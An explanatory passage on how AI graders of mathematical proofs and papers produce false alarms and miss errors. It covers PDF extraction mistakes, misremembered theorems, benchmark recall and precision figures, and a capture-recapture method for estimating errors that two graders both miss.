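Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* that they withdrew an objection to a lemma after looking at the typeset page. In the manuscript, a bar over the symbol for winning a round turns it into the symbol for losing one. Software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the procedure appeared to continue while the average chance of winning, rather than losing, was greater than δ. With 1,000 independent rounds, a 95% chance of winning each and δ = 0.1, the real procedure stops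 immediately because the chance of losing is only 5%. The altered procedure would add all 1,000 rounds, although the lemma allows at most 512, so the objection was correct for the altered formula.

Text extraction errors also mislead AI graders. Bianchi and colleagues traced several of their checker's false alarms to such errors, including one where extraction had dropped the square root from a correct rate of 1/√n. Hypotheses are especially vulnerable because a single wrong symbol can reverse them. Anyone who receives an objection to a hypothesis should check the hypothesis on the original page before contacting the author.

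Some false alarms come instead from flaws in the model's knowledge. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked an expert to examine objections by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to a withdrawn geometry paper. The real gap was in the main arguments for two theorems, but both models objected only to Section 3, the one part the gap didn't affect. o3 claimed that the paper had misused the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism, a theorem that connects geometry with modular forms, but the paper had used it correctly. Son and colleagues note that the formula may look different in the paper from its usual form online, and that recognising the two as equivalent takes real understanding of the subject. A grader that remembers a theorem inexactly can therefore reject a correct application of it, as well as accept a bad one.

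A comparison with another proof can mislead a grader too. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts confirmed 26 of the 29 errors that an AI check had reported in AI-written proofs. In the other three, the AI judge had compared the proof with a more extensive one by Heath and objected to a missing case that the statement to be proved didn't include.

OpenAI's volume also contains a proof of a geometric inequality. One specialist called for major revision, partly because the proof treats the hypotheses needed for its positivity arguments too briefly. The reviewer had no counterexample, and the objection has not been settled. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the result as "verification incomplete", which is close to a formal label for unverified hypotheses. OpenAI has published a complete Lean proof of the main result, so the doubt concerns the written argument more than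 the theorem.

Sienicki and Sienicki also report that a researcher named Zhou, working separately from OpenAI but with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, constructed another counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture. If Zhou's counterexample is correct, the conjecture is false whether or not OpenAI's groups satisfy the two disputed conditions, though this wouldn't settle whether they do.

The two Sienickis summarise 18 reviews from a project they organised, so their account is not independent. The reviewers report no confirmed error in any of the ten main results, but several say they didn't check every step.

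### Errors that nobody reports

To measure how many errors AI graders miss, Son and colleagues collected 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, all serious enough for a correction or a retraction. In May 2025, the best of ten models, o3, found 21.1% of these errors in a single run, and only 6.1% of its objections matched an error on the list. Real errors missing from the list counted as false alarms, though the researchers came across only one.

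o3 was far better at finding mathematical errors than its average across all types of error suggests. More than a quarter of the errors were duplicated images, and o3 found none of those in four runs. It found 62.6% of the 37 errors in equations and proofs at least once in four runs, compared with 36.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and less than 5% for the other models. The test is old, so these results are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't separate misapplied theorems from wrong calculations.

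Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers to measure what share their GPT-5 checker would catch. It found 60%, including two-thirds of the mathematical mistakes. Some of the increase from the earlier test's 21% surely reflects rapid progress, but that test consisted of errors that authors had originally overlooked, while this one included wrong citations and simple miscalculations.

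The checker raised an average of 4.7 objections per paper. If its 83% precision and 60% catch rate applied to all 2,500 papers, each paper would contain about 6.5 real mistakes on average, and the checker would have missed 2.6 of them. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as natural ones.

Retracted papers seem to offer a more natural test, but they can be hard to score. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a withdrawal notice that says only that Lemma 9 is flawed. An AI reviewer had objected that the paper didn't convincingly establish Lemmas 7 and 9. A model that compared the review with the notice did not count them as an exact match. That could be too harsh, since the review pointed to the right lemma, or fair, since doubting a complicated lemma is not the same as finding its flaw. If the notice had named a failed condition, the comparison would have had a definite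 answer.

The missing conditions that Browning and colleagues list could form a small test of this kind. Each entry pairs a printed theorem with the assumption it needs, so a researcher could give the original papers to another grader and check which missing assumptions it identifies. However, the list has only nine conditions, and since AI models found most of them, it probably contains few that models tend to overlook. It would also test theorem statements, not proof steps.

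Experts can also read papers or proofs in which the grader found no errors. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, experts read 18 proofs drawn at random from a class of 371 that the AI check had not marked as wrong. A sample this small can reveal a grader that misses most errors, but not one that misses a rare kind. Even if all 18 proofs were sound, at the 95% confidence level up to 15% of the 371 (about 57 proofs) could still be flawed. Castillo-Ramirez says that the number of mistakes the AI missed in the remaining papers is unknown.

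We can estimate how many errors two graders both missed in the same way that ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one grader finds 50 real errors in a set of papers, a second finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second grader found 20 of the first one's 50 errors, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the errors, there are 100 in total, and 30 are on neither list.

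This works only if the two graders' misses are independent. If the papers contain 25 more errors that both graders always miss, neither list changes, so the estimate is still 100.
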